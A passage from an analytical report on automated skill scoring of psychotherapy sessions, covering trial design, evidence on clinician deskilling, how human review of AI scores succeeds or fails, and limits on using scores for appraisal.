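Project AFFECT, Creed and colleagues' planned Philadelphia trial of Lyssn's CBT scores, is much closer to ordinary practice than the laboratory studies. Under the protocol, five community clinics start with their usual supervision, and every two months the researchers draw an envelope to decide which clinic gets the scores next. They can then compare each therapist's sessions before and after the switch, and clinics that have switched with those still waiting.

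The trial finished on 31 January 2026. Its protocol expected at least 1,875 clients, enough to detect an effect on clients of 0.15 standard deviations, but Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registry records, gives an enrolment of 449. If precision depended only on the number of clients, a sample a quarter of the planned size could reliably detect only effects about twice as large. Syfrah's record dates from March 2026 and lists only the protocol as a related publication.

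The bigger problem is that the researchers judge whether therapists have improved by the same scores that therapists and supervisors are trying to raise. Lyssn's software scores every session on the CTRS in both phases, and therapists and supervisors see these scores in the second phase.

Let S be the software's score for a session, T the score that experts would give, and E the software's error, so that S = T + E. The effect of feedback on the score is then:

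change in S = change in T + change in E

If the software always scores three points too high, the error cancels out when the two phases are compared, which is an advantage of scoring both the same way. But feedback can change the error. A therapist might find that asking "What was most useful today?" at the end of each session raises the score on the feedback item, and start asking it by rote without taking in the answer. Experts would give little credit for this, but the software might give a lot. A four-point rise in the score could then reflect four points of skill, or one point of skill and three points from learning what raises the score.

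Lyssn's earlier accuracy figures cannot answer this question, because they come from sessions by therapists who had never seen the scores. The trial could also understate therapists' progress if they improve in ways that the software detects poorly.

The trial's other main outcomes are less open to this problem. Clients fill in questionnaires on depression and anxiety before each session, and therapists report who drops out. If clients recover faster once their clinic has the scores, that would be good evidence for the feedback. If the fidelity scores rise but clients do no better, therapists may have learned to raise their scores without becoming more skilled, or they may have become more skilled at CBT without much benefit to clients. The second explanation is plausible because the average link between fidelity and outcomes is weak.

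Human ratings could distinguish between these explanations fairly cheaply, since the platform records sessions in both phases. Experts could rate 100 recordings from each phase without knowing which phase each came from. At Philadelphia's price for an expert rating, this would cost $20,000 to $25,000. If the sessions were independent, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The actual chance would be somewhat lower because many sessions would come from the same therapists.

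Even with this addition, the trial could not test for deskilling. Clinics that get the scores keep them until the end of the trial, so nobody sees how their therapists work once the scores are taken away. Therapists also don't rate their own sessions under the protocol.

### What happens when the tool is gone

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use software that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before the software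 arrived and 22.4% afterwards.

This study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes between them could have contributed to the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example, or the doctors may have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal for other researchers to test.

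A Norwegian team, including Yuichi Mori from the earlier study, has since done so. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

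| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline, so the researchers found no lasting learning and no deskilling.

The Norwegian study was also large enough for its results to make a fall as big as the earlier one unlikely. The earlier drop, from 28.4% to 22.4%, corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, where 1 means no change. For all 13 Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.95, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.11. The comparison is rough because one team counted adenomas and the other counted polyps above a certain size.

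The study could still have missed some deskilling. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have masked a loss of skill, and three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies after the software was removed. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would have affected them little.

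Neither study's findings apply directly to therapists. Colonoscopy software does part of the doctor's work during the procedure, while scoring software leaves the session to the therapist. The closer parallel is a supervisor who reads the software's flags before listening to recordings and then has to rate a session without them.

People can also learn errors from a tool. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis followed a simple rule, such as that patients with mostly dark cells were ill. A supposed AI system labelled the first 60 pictures and was always wrong about one mixture, such as 60% dark and 40% light. The volunteers then judged 25 more pictures alone.

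The third experiment had 243 participants. Some received a message before starting that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and one group never had the system's help. These are the error rates for the mixture that the system always got wrong.

| Group | First 60 pictures | Last 25 pictures, all unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI system, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Had the AI system, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
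| Never had the AI system | 4% | 6% |

After the system was removed, people who had used it without a warning still made its mistake significantly more often than people who had never used it. They picked up the mistake even though most had noticed that the system made errors and, on average, they estimated its error rate of about one in six quite accurately.

The benefit of the warning is less certain than the table suggests. Although the warned group did not differ significantly from the group that never had the system, it also did not differ significantly from the unwarned group. The second experiment gives stronger evidence of a benefit, because warned participants made significantly fewer errors over the whole task. Their error rate in the unaided part was about 14%, compared with about 28% for the others.

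The first experiment tested how to word the information about the recommendations' accuracy. Students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors in the second half of the assisted part than students who read nothing about accuracy. Students who read that 80% were correct did not do significantly better than the uninformed group, though the two informed groups did not differ significantly. This is a modest reason to give therapists an error rate instead of the percentage of human performance that Lyssn advertises.

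In the third experiment, people who had used the system also leaned towards its error when the cells were exactly half dark and half light, a mixture it had never labelled. The warnings in the first two experiments had no significant effect on such pictures. The bias on evenly mixed pictures may be the finding that matters most for scoring, because therapy sessions contain many moments that reasonable raters could mark either way. A supervisor who has read a hundred reports in which only direct questions count as exploring other explanations may start to apply that rule when scoring without the software.

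These experiments lasted about 15 minutes and had laypeople do an easy visual task with no real patients. They show that a mistake can persist for minutes after the tool is removed. An experienced supervisor has firmer standards, but may also use the same software for years.

### The argument about reasoning

Some psychologists expect deskilling on more general grounds. Gavazzi (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Competence* that clinicians build expertise by making judgements, getting them wrong and revising them. A language model can write a case formulation or treatment plan that looks as good as the clinician's own, so the clinician can skip this process without anyone noticing.

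Gavazzi describes an invented psychologist, Dr. Mendez, who at first asks a language model for occasional suggestions. Because it is convenient, Mendez consults it earlier and earlier, until the model drafts every judgement and Mendez only revises it. The clients notice nothing and the records look fine. Gavazzi makes a similar argument about progress notes, because writing one forces a psychologist to work out what happened and why they responded as they did.

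Gavazzi argues this without data on psychologists who lost skill in this way. The argument also concerns software that writes the clinician's notes and formulations, whereas automated scoring gives feedback on work the therapist has already done, which can prompt thought as well as replace it. But the order of events matters in both cases, because a therapist who reads the report before thinking about the session starts from the software's judgement, much as Mendez does.

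If Gavazzi is right that the decline is invisible, good records and satisfied clients are not evidence against it. The claim is hard to refute by watching clinicians who still have their tools, but it can be tested by watching them work without the tools.

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, makes a broader case, including the worry that junior psychologists may never develop the basic skills their seniors take for granted. Van Zyl acknowledges that much of this is extrapolation from other fields. The main evidence is the first colonoscopy study, a survey of 666 people in which heavier AI users did worse on critical thinking, and an experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model wrote worse without it. The survey cannot show which came first, since people who think less critically may simply use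 AI more. None of the three studied psychotherapists, and the commentary appeared shortly before the Norwegian results weakened the case from colonoscopy.

Gavazzi's remedy is for clinicians to reason before consulting the software. For skill scores, therapists could be required to rate the session themselves before opening the report. CARE already does something similar by commenting only on replies that the trainee has sent. Rating first would also give therapists practice at judging sessions, because they would commit to a rating and then see the software's.

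This only works if the answers are good. A trainee who learned to predict Pillai and colleagues' program perfectly would still agree with expert supervisors less than the supervisors agree with each other. The program could teach a beginner something about judging homework, but a beginner who used it to learn to judge collaboration and guided discovery would mostly learn its errors.

### A trial that would decide

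In psychotherapy, researchers have measured short-term gains in a few countable skills, mostly among novices typing to simulated clients and mostly with software doing the scoring. Louie and colleagues also measured how accurately novices rate themselves. Three other claims are inferred from other fields or from general reasoning: that therapists lose the ability to assess their own sessions, that trainees never gain it, and that supervisors lose the ability to judge a session by listening to it.

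To test them, researchers could randomly assign qualified therapists to one of three groups for six months. One group would get automated reports after each session. Another would get the same reports, but could open them only after rating the session themselves. The third would spend the same time reviewing their own recordings without scores. The software would be removed at the end of the six months. Researchers would collect recordings before the trial, just after the removal and three months later.

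Experts would score the recordings without knowing the group or the date. The therapists would rate the same sessions on the same items, and the researchers would measure how often each therapist agreed with the experts. Average confidence would not be enough, because a therapist who overrates some items and underrates others can look accurate overall. The researchers should also check whether therapists' mistakes have come to resemble the software's, especially on skills the software scores inaccurately.

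The group without scores is essential because therapists' skills tend to fade anyway. If skill dropped after the feedback was removed but stayed above that group's level, the feedback would have left a lasting benefit. If it dropped to the same level, the feedback would have helped only while therapists were receiving it. Only a drop below that level would be deskilling. The accuracy of therapists' self-ratings needs the same comparison, and it could fall even while their skill in sessions rose.

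Such a trial is affordable. It would need about 98 therapists per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. Adjusting for therapists' starting skill would cut that to about 63 per group if starting skill correlated at 0.6 with final skill. With three groups of 63 and two recordings per therapist at each of the three points, experts would rate 1,134 sessions, which would cost roughly $113,000 to $142,000 at Philadelphia prices.

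Trainees would need a separate trial that began in their first term, before any had seen a score. Supervisors would need a different test. For a year, half could work mainly from scores and half from recordings. Then all of them would rate, without software, a set of sessions that an expert panel had already scored.

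## How human review of the scores can work, and when it fails

The usual safeguard against a wrong score is to have a person check it. The check can range from rating the whole recording again to clicking "approve" under a finished report. How many errors remain depends on who checks, which sessions they review, whether they have already seen the score, what evidence they have, and whether they can change the result.

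### Choosing the reviewer

*Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), work group guidance from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, points out that psychologists cannot spot an omission unless they could name what is missing. Someone who checks CTS-Psy scores therefore has to know the scale as well as the therapy.

The therapist's own supervisor knows the client's history and treatment plan, but may also have a settled opinion of the therapist. An outside rater has no such opinion, but doesn't know the client's history or treatment plan either. So the supervisor is better for checking feedback before a therapist reads it, and the outside rater is better for measuring the software's accuracy or settling a dispute that could affect someone's job.

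Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested emissions figures, supposedly from an AI system, against tables in company reports. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. The participants were laypeople and the task had definite right answers, but a clinic that assigns checking to the person most enthusiastic about the software may be choosing a poor reviewer.

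The review form can also discourage disagreement. When participants had to supply the right figure for every error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. A review page that lets reviewers agree with one click but makes them write a paragraph to disagree could have the same effect. Asking for a short reason either way would even out the effort, though the experiment did not test this.

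There is only weak evidence that a human supervisor notices weaknesses that a language model overlooks. In *Can AI Technologies Support Clinical Supervision?*, Cioffi, Ragozzino and colleagues (2025) gave one written case to an experienced supervisor and twice to ChatGPT-4, with and without a detailed prompt about Gestalt therapy. Trainees rated the feedback from 1 to 4 without knowing its source.

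| Feedback from | Highlights areas for improvement | Empathic approach |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | 3.32 | 2.64 |
| ChatGPT-4 with the prompt | 2.88 | 3.33 |
| ChatGPT-4 without the prompt | 3.28 | 2.28 |

The supervisor highlighted areas for improvement better than the prompted model did, but only about as well as the unprompted one. The prompt seems to have made the feedback kinder and less critical. The study used one case, one supervisor and 22 to 25 ratings of each piece of feedback, and it compared 16 qualities, so chance could explain some of the differences. The trainees judged whether the feedback pointed out weaknesses, not whether the therapist had them.

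A follow-up, *Inclusivity and Innovation* (2025), tested a new prompt on the same case but had no human supervisor for comparison. The researchers judged the results themselves, partly by having ChatGPT analyse the feedback and then correcting its analysis.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who has seen the score is no longer an independent check on it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. As in behavioural coding, reasonable people often disagree about which label fits. Working alone, annotators chose by majority 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they could see the proposals, they chose 81% to 87%, and telling them that the proposals came from an AI made little difference.

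The annotators were not experts, and some of the labels they adopted may have been improvements. But the experiment shows that a clinic can get an inflated accuracy score if it tests a model against reviewers who have seen the model's proposals. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against the labels of people who had worked alone. The same model scored 0.79 when the reviewers had seen its proposals, because they had shifted their labels towards them.

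Trials in medicine give less support for having people judge before they see the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first did better by a statistically significant 8.9 points.

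The AI alone averaged 87%, however, so relying on it usually helped. By contrast, on the assumptions used earlier, an expert supervisor who disagreed with Pillai and colleagues' program about a skill score would be right about 70% of the time. Relying on the software would make such supervisors less accurate, so they have more reason to judge each item before seeing the software's score.

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can still change it for the worse. Among the physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's answer improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists also became more accurate, whether they diagnosed first or worked alongside the AI, but some gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

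The reviewer's opinion can also influence the software's output. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A supervisor who pastes their own notes into the prompt may therefore get scores that repeat their own opinion. The software should score the session before it receives any human rating.

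### How many errors review removes

A clinic can re-rate every session, send the sessions that the software is least sure about to a person, audit a random sample, or review only the scores that therapists challenge. A simple formula helps to compare these procedures:

errors left = E − r(1 − d) + c × o

E is the number of wrong scores, and reviewers check r of them. They let a share d of those r scores stand, which Beck and colleagues call undercorrection. They also check c correct scores and wrongly overturn a share o of them, which Beck and colleagues call overcorrection.

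In this invented example, software marks 100 sessions as pass or fail, and an expert panel would disagree with 30 of the marks. The software sends the 20 sessions it is least sure about to a supervisor, and 15 of those marks are wrong. The supervisor lets 40% of the wrong marks stand and overturns 20% of the correct ones. This corrects 9 errors and adds 1, leaving 30 − 9 + 1 = 22 errors.

Of these 22 errors, 15 are in sessions nobody opened, six are errors the supervisor saw and let stand, and one is new. The number of wrong scores that reach the supervisor therefore matters most. Halving d would leave 19 errors, cutting o to zero would leave 21, and even a perfect supervisor would leave 15. Better software would also help a lot. If E fell to 20 and half of the wrong scores still reached the supervisor, 16 errors would remain.

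The obvious remedy is to review more sessions, but with this supervisor it makes things worse.

| Procedure | Wrong scores reviewed | Correct scores reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 100 sessions | 30 | 70 | 26 |
| Review the 20 with the lowest confidence | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| Review 20 at random | 6 | 14 | 29.2 |
| Review 15 that therapists challenge | 10 | 5 | 25 |

A supervisor who reviews every session sees 70 correct scores and wrongly overturns one in five of them. Reviewing a batch of sessions reduces errors only if the share of wrong scores in it is above o / (1 − d + o), where o is the share of correct scores the supervisor overturns and d is the share of wrong scores the supervisor accepts. Here that threshold is 25%. In the 80 sessions that the software did not send to the supervisor, only 19% of the scores are wrong, so reviewing them would add errors on balance.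 If the supervisor overturned only 5% of correct scores, a full review would leave 15.5 errors and the threshold would drop to about 8%.

The example unrealistically keeps d and o the same for every procedure. Someone who rates sessions without seeing the score would probably let fewer wrong scores stand, but might also overturn more correct ones because they wouldn't have the score to guide them. A second rater who settles disagreements could reduce both kinds of mistake, but would add cost.

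A clinic can measure d and o for its own reviewers by occasionally giving them sessions that an expert panel has already rated. Without this check, the clinic cannot know whether its review removes more errors than it adds.

### Routing by confidence, and what it misses

Sending low-confidence scores to a person for review works only if the software has low confidence in the sessions it scores wrongly. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an AI model grading other clinical software cannot refer failures that it does not detect.

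Some programs, including Pillai and colleagues', give no measure of confidence. One substitute is to run the program twice and send a supervisor the items whose answers changed, which would be about six per session. On each of these items, one of the two answers must be wrong, so each run would average about three errors among the six.

If experts would mark 20% of items as unmet, as assumed earlier, each run makes about 11 errors. The check would direct the supervisor to items where about half of the labels are wrong, so reviewing them is a good use of time. But it would miss about eight of the 11 errors, because the program makes them in both runs.

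Using several different models may not solve the problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of software for children's medicine in which AI graders agreed with one another more than with physicians. The graders' safety ratings agreed with the physicians', but when asked to pass or fail each answer, the graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians considered unsafe.

Checks on the recording are more dependable, but they catch only certain failures. CORE-MI's checks stopped 16 of 112 test sessions, in every case because the software had attributed less than a tenth of the talking to one person. Flemotomos and colleagues report that excluding these sessions raised the average correlation between the software's and the human coders' counts of therapist behaviours from 0.45 to 0.57. The checks removed some bad reports, but the remaining ones still agreed only moderately with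 the coders.

Scores near a pass mark also deserve review. Suppose a program's CTRS totals typically miss the expert total by about five points in either direction. If the pass mark is 40, the expert total would fall below it about 42% of the time when the program gives a 41, and about 2% of the time when it gives a 50. A clinic can identify scores near the pass mark without a confidence score from the software.

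Under any routing rule, someone also has to review a random sample of the sessions it leaves out. In the example above, a sample of 20 of the 80 unreviewed sessions would contain about four wrong scores on average, enough to show that the rule misses many errors. A clean audit is less conclusive, because the true error rate could still be almost 10% even if 30 random sessions contain no errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors work without seeing the software's output, and that they also sample cases where it matched the reviewer's judgment, since both may be wrong.

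Audits need to continue, because reviewers change their behaviour over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking carefully. If therapists' supervisors overturn fewer scores each month, a clinic faces the same uncertainty and can resolve it only with blind ratings.

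### What a small expert sample can correct

A random sample of expert ratings can correct a clinic's average score, even if the software is biased. Pillai and colleagues did this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many machine scores with a few expert ones. The estimate has two parts:

expert average ≈ software's average on the unrated sessions + average of (expert score − software score) on the rated sessions

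Suppose the software marks 80% of items as met across 288 sessions that experts have not rated. In 30 other sessions that experts have rated, the software marks 82% of items as met and the experts mark 76%. The software's figure for those 30 sessions is six percentage points too high, so the corrected average for the 288 sessions is 74%.

The method also gives a margin of error. The standard error is √(s²/288 + g²/30), where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the software's scores between sessions and g is the spread of the gaps between expert and software scores. If s is 10 points and g is 6, the margin of error is about 2.4 points. With the 30 expert ratings alone, it would be 3.6 points if their spread was also 10. Adding the software's scores therefore makes 30 expert ratings about as informative as 65 expert ratings alone.

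This gain disappears if the software's scores match the experts' scores poorly. If g were 10 instead of 6, the margin would be about 3.8 points, slightly worse than without the software. The method also assumes that the rated sessions are a random sample of the same kind of sessions as the unrated ones, so recordings that therapists volunteered would not be suitable.

The same calculation cannot correct an individual therapist's score, because it subtracts the average gap from every score. With a spread of 6 points, a session with a corrected score of 74% could easily have an expert score between 62% and 86%. For some therapists, the correction increases the error. If the software scores a therapist 15 points too low because it mistranscribes their accented speech, subtracting another 6 points leaves the score 21 points too low.

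To correct one therapist's average, experts would have to rate a random sample of that therapist's sessions. If the sample were large enough to be useful, the clinic would hardly need the software. A corrected average can also lead people to trust individual reports too much. If a model's scores were as inflated as the larger Gemma's, the method could correct the clinic's average, but each therapist's report would still be just as inflated.

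A correction is valid only for the software version that produced the scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of commercial programs that write medical notes, in which changing only the AI grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a vendor changes its model or prompt, the clinic has to compare new scores with expert ratings again.

### Showing confidence and giving reasons

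Showing reviewers how confident the system is can help if it makes them check doubtful scores more closely. The best evidence is the trial of such cues with physicians described earlier, but it tested diagnosis, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent trial with skill scores.

For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who tried software that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists liked plots showing how uncertain a prediction was and lists of the answers that counted for and against it. They would rely on the software for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and wanted ongoing data on its performance. The interviews measured trust, which is useful only if it is higher when the software is right.

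A clinic should test the software's confidence figures before showing them to reviewers. Experts should agree with about 80% of the scores that the software marks with 80% confidence. If they agree with only 60%, showing the figure will make reviewers less careful than they would be without it.

Explanations of AI output have often failed to protect against errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study it cites, adding explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

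*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzed skin cancer studies to compare clinicians who had AI support with clinicians and software working alone. Clinicians with AI support did 8.4 points better than clinicians alone, but 2.1 points worse than the software alone. When the support included explanations, they did 7.1 points better than clinicians alone and 3.3 points worse than the software. Explanations did not help clinicians use the software better, though the results with and without them differed only slightly.

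Quotations are more useful than general reasons because a reviewer can check them. If the software marks an item as met and quotes the therapist, a supervisor can play the passage and decide in a minute whether it supports the mark. An item marked as unmet often has no passage to quote, so reviewers who check only the quotations will find items wrongly marked as met more easily than items wrongly marked as unmet.

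### Letting therapists challenge a score

Therapists can help with false flags because they often remember what they said. Contestability means that the person assessed can challenge a score with evidence and have it changed. Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on CORE-MI, proposed contestability as a principle for software that evaluates people in *Designing Contestability* (2017). They wanted the software to link its scores to the transcript, show its confidence, and let people correct mistakes and add context.

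Each of these deals with a different kind of error. A link to the transcript can show that the software missed a gently worded question. A confidence score helps the therapist see which marks are most worth disputing. A correction can fix a transcript that attributes the client's words to the therapist. Added context can explain why the therapist dropped the agenda when the client arrived drunk.

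CORE-MI's report already provides the transcript and recording, and users can attach notes to particular moments. But a note doesn't change a score unless somebody has the authority and time to act on it. Otherwise, a therapist who writes "this was a reflection" beside a wrong label may still see the same fidelity score in an appraisal, with no effective way to contest it.

In a workable procedure, a therapist who disputes a score would point to a passage or explain the circumstances, and an independent rater would judge that item from the recording. The clinic could mix in a few undisputed items so that the rater doesn't know which score is disputed. If the score changes, the totals and the written advice must change too. In Pillai and colleagues' system, one corrected item could alter which three categories the program chooses for its suggestions. The clinic should also keep the original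 score, since deleting it would hide how often the software is wrong.

Therapists' challenges leave many errors uncorrected, because few therapists will dispute a score that is too high. Whether therapists challenge a score also depends on their confidence and status. The novices in Hirsch and colleagues' later interviews tended to accept the computer's assessment, so the people who receive most of the feedback may be the least likely to challenge it. A low number of challenges is therefore poor evidence that the scores are right.

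Challenges are a risky source of training data because nearly all successful ones raise a score. A developer who retrained the software only on these corrections would probably make it give higher scores and miss more problems. Corrections from random audits would not have this bias.

### When review costs more than it saves

If a supervisor has to listen to the whole recording and mark every item before seeing the software's score, the clinic saves no time on that session. Letting reviewers see the software's suggestions as they work may not save time either. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. The annotators were also more confident in their answers when they had the suggestions, so reviewers at a clinic would probably say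 the suggestions helped if asked.

In the invented example, reviewing the 20 least certain sessions would cost $2,000 to $2,500 at Philadelphia's price for an expert rating. This would remove eight errors, at about $250 to $310 each. Reviewing all 100 sessions would cost $10,000 to $12,500 and remove only four errors, so each error removed would cost ten times as much.

Claims about savings usually compare the software with rating every session by hand, which almost no clinic does. For supervisors who seldom listen to sessions now, any serious review of scores would be extra work. A supervisor with six therapists who each see 20 clients a week would have 120 scores a week, and reviewing a fifth of them in full would take at least 24 hours.

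Checking only what will reach the therapist would take much less time. If each therapist received one report a week, the same supervisor could spend ten minutes on each report, looking for passages that contradict its three suggestions, and finish in an hour. This would catch some false flags before they became bad advice. It would not catch missed problems, so the clinic would still need occasional blind ratings of randomly chosen sessions. Rating one session per therapist every three months would mean two sessions a month for this supervisor.

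Listening to sessions has benefits beyond checking the software. A supervisor who has heard a session can discuss it with the therapist, notice things that no scale covers, and stay in practice as a rater. Clinics with time for only a few recordings may get more from them by choosing some at random, rating them before opening the software's report, and discussing the disagreements in supervision.

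## What assistive-only use permits, and what holds it in place

Human review reduces the number of wrong scores. An assistive-only rule limits the harm from the remaining errors by allowing a score to inform a clinician's judgement but not to decide anything by itself. An organisation can follow this rule on paper while the score still determines almost every decision.

### Sorting the uses

The table shows how the rule applies to seven uses. Remediation is a formal plan of extra training or supervision for someone whose work has fallen short.

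| Use of the score | Does the rule allow it? | What a wrong score can do |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist reviews a session in private | Yes | Make the therapist drop something that worked |
| A therapist and supervisor prepare for supervision | Yes | Fill the meeting with the wrong topic |
| A clinic chooses sessions for expert review | Yes, with some sessions chosen at random | Put one therapist under more scrutiny than another |
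| A training body certifies a therapist | Only alongside an expert's own rating | Delay a career, or pass someone who isn't ready |
| A supervisor orders remediation | Only alongside an expert's own rating | Leave a mark on the therapist's record |
| An employer sets pay or dismisses someone | Only if the case stands without the score | Cost the therapist income or a job |
| An insurer decides what to pay for | Not if payment follows from the score | Cut a clinic's income or end a client's treatment |

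The assistive-only rule helps least in private self-review, because the therapist can act on a false flag without anyone else's agreement. Better scores and advice would help there, but restrictions on use would not. At an insurer, by contrast, the person who approves a payment has usually not heard the session and may not be a clinician, so there is no clinical judgement for the score to assist.

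Software can produce an unfair result even if it only chooses sessions for review, the use Pillai and colleagues suggest for their software to save experts' time. Suppose two therapists each record 100 sessions and make a serious mistake in 10 of them. The software flags 30 sessions by the first therapist, whose accent it transcribes badly, and 10 by the second. If the flags are unrelated to the mistakes, a supervisor who listens to every flagged session will find about three mistakes by the first therapist and one by the second.

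An expert has confirmed all four mistakes, yet the first therapist looks three times as bad because the software determined which sessions the expert reviewed. Counting mistakes per session reviewed would correct this example, since both therapists have a rate of one in ten. When the flags are partly right, only a random sample of each therapist's sessions gives a fair comparison.

### Where developers and professional bodies draw the line

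Flemotomos and colleagues built a classifier that predicts whether a CBT session reaches the CTRS pass mark. In 2021 they warned of a "dystopian scenario" in which therapists lose their jobs for failing to meet a black-box model's standards. They wanted the software to make supervisors more efficient and help therapists assess themselves, and they wanted users to be trained in what the scores mean.

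Their own data show that such a score would work badly as a minimum standard for employment. Human raters put 76% of the sessions below the pass mark of 40, so an employer who required a 40 would have failed those sessions even with perfect software. Some of these sessions, though, came from therapists who had not yet had the training.

The classifier also worked best when the developers gave it information about the clinic, the type of service and clients, and the therapist's stage of training, as well as the session itself. In the most accurate version, this raised the F1 score from 0.64 to 0.73. Two therapists who said exactly the same words could therefore get different results because they worked at different clinics. That may be acceptable in an estimate of average quality across a city, but a result that depends partly on the clinic is a poor reason to dismiss someone.

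Pillai and colleagues rule out decisions by the software alone. They don't exclude using its output for certification or performance reviews, but say that a person must check it first. The protection this gives depends on how thorough the check is.

The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI is more general. Under the guidance, as summarised by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy (the association's Division 29), AI should augment human decision-making and psychologists remain as accountable as before. In September 2026, the Society's work group applied this to scores for trainees, saying that AI-generated competency ratings should never be the sole basis for high-stakes decisions such as remediation or advancement. It added that trainees are entitled to know how their programme uses such tools and to have a genuine opportunity to decline.

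The weak point is the word "sole", because a score can dominate a decision without being its only basis. Suppose a training programme gives equal weight to a supervisor's mark and a software score, both out of 100. The supervisor gives nearly everyone about 85, with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the software's scores have a standard deviation of 10. If the two are uncorrelated, the software accounts for about 96% of the variation in the trainees' totals (10² / (10² + 2²) ≈ 0.96), although the programme could truthfully say that the software counts for only half.

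A stricter test is whether the decision would stand without the score. A supervisor who orders remediation should be able to justify it to someone who has never seen the software's report, using recordings, an expert's rating or complaints. If the supervisor can't, the decision was based on the score, even if the file contains other evidence.

A clinic that ignored all of these statements would face no penalty from any of their sources. Flemotomos and colleagues set out their limits in a research paper, as do Pillai and colleagues, who also plan to publish their code and will then have little control over who runs it. The Society describes its report as guidance from a work group, not as association policy or a practice guideline.

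### How a score meant for learning reaches a manager

A clinic normally pays for the software, so it decides who can see the results. Lyssn offers employers reports on individual team members as well as on sessions. A clinic may therefore be able to move from feedback to appraisal just by changing who has a login, without collecting any new data.

The best evidence of this drift comes from an opioid treatment programme in Washington State, where 11 counsellors volunteered to record sessions with Lyssn's software (Peavy, Klipsch and colleagues, 2024, *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs*). Several of the researchers worked for Lyssn. The team held two focus groups with counsellors and two with supervisors.

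The counsellors mostly wanted to get better at motivational interviewing, and one said they didn't want to wait for a supervisor to give feedback three times a year. Supervisors also liked the idea, partly because the programme was about to require records of each counsellor's progress. One supervisor, who had previously kept such notes only for corrective action plans, welcomed software that would help with them. Peavy and colleagues suggest that the reports would take "some of the guesswork out of performance evaluation". Nobody in the study misused a score, but people in this small pilot were already discussing the same reports as a way to learn and as a way to judge staff.

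The supervisors expected some resistance. One thought that counsellors might fear the supervisor's judgement or worry about getting into trouble. Counsellors worried that outsiders might get access to the recordings, or that police or child welfare agencies might subpoena them. The participants were volunteers, so colleagues who disliked the idea more strongly probably did not take part.

Surveillance also came up in Hirsch and colleagues' interviews about CORE-MI, where a few counsellors worried about misuse at work. But according to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018), the counsellors thought the tool was particularly valuable for feedback during certification. That is also when a private learning score is most likely to become a test, because the people giving the feedback may also decide whether the trainee passes.

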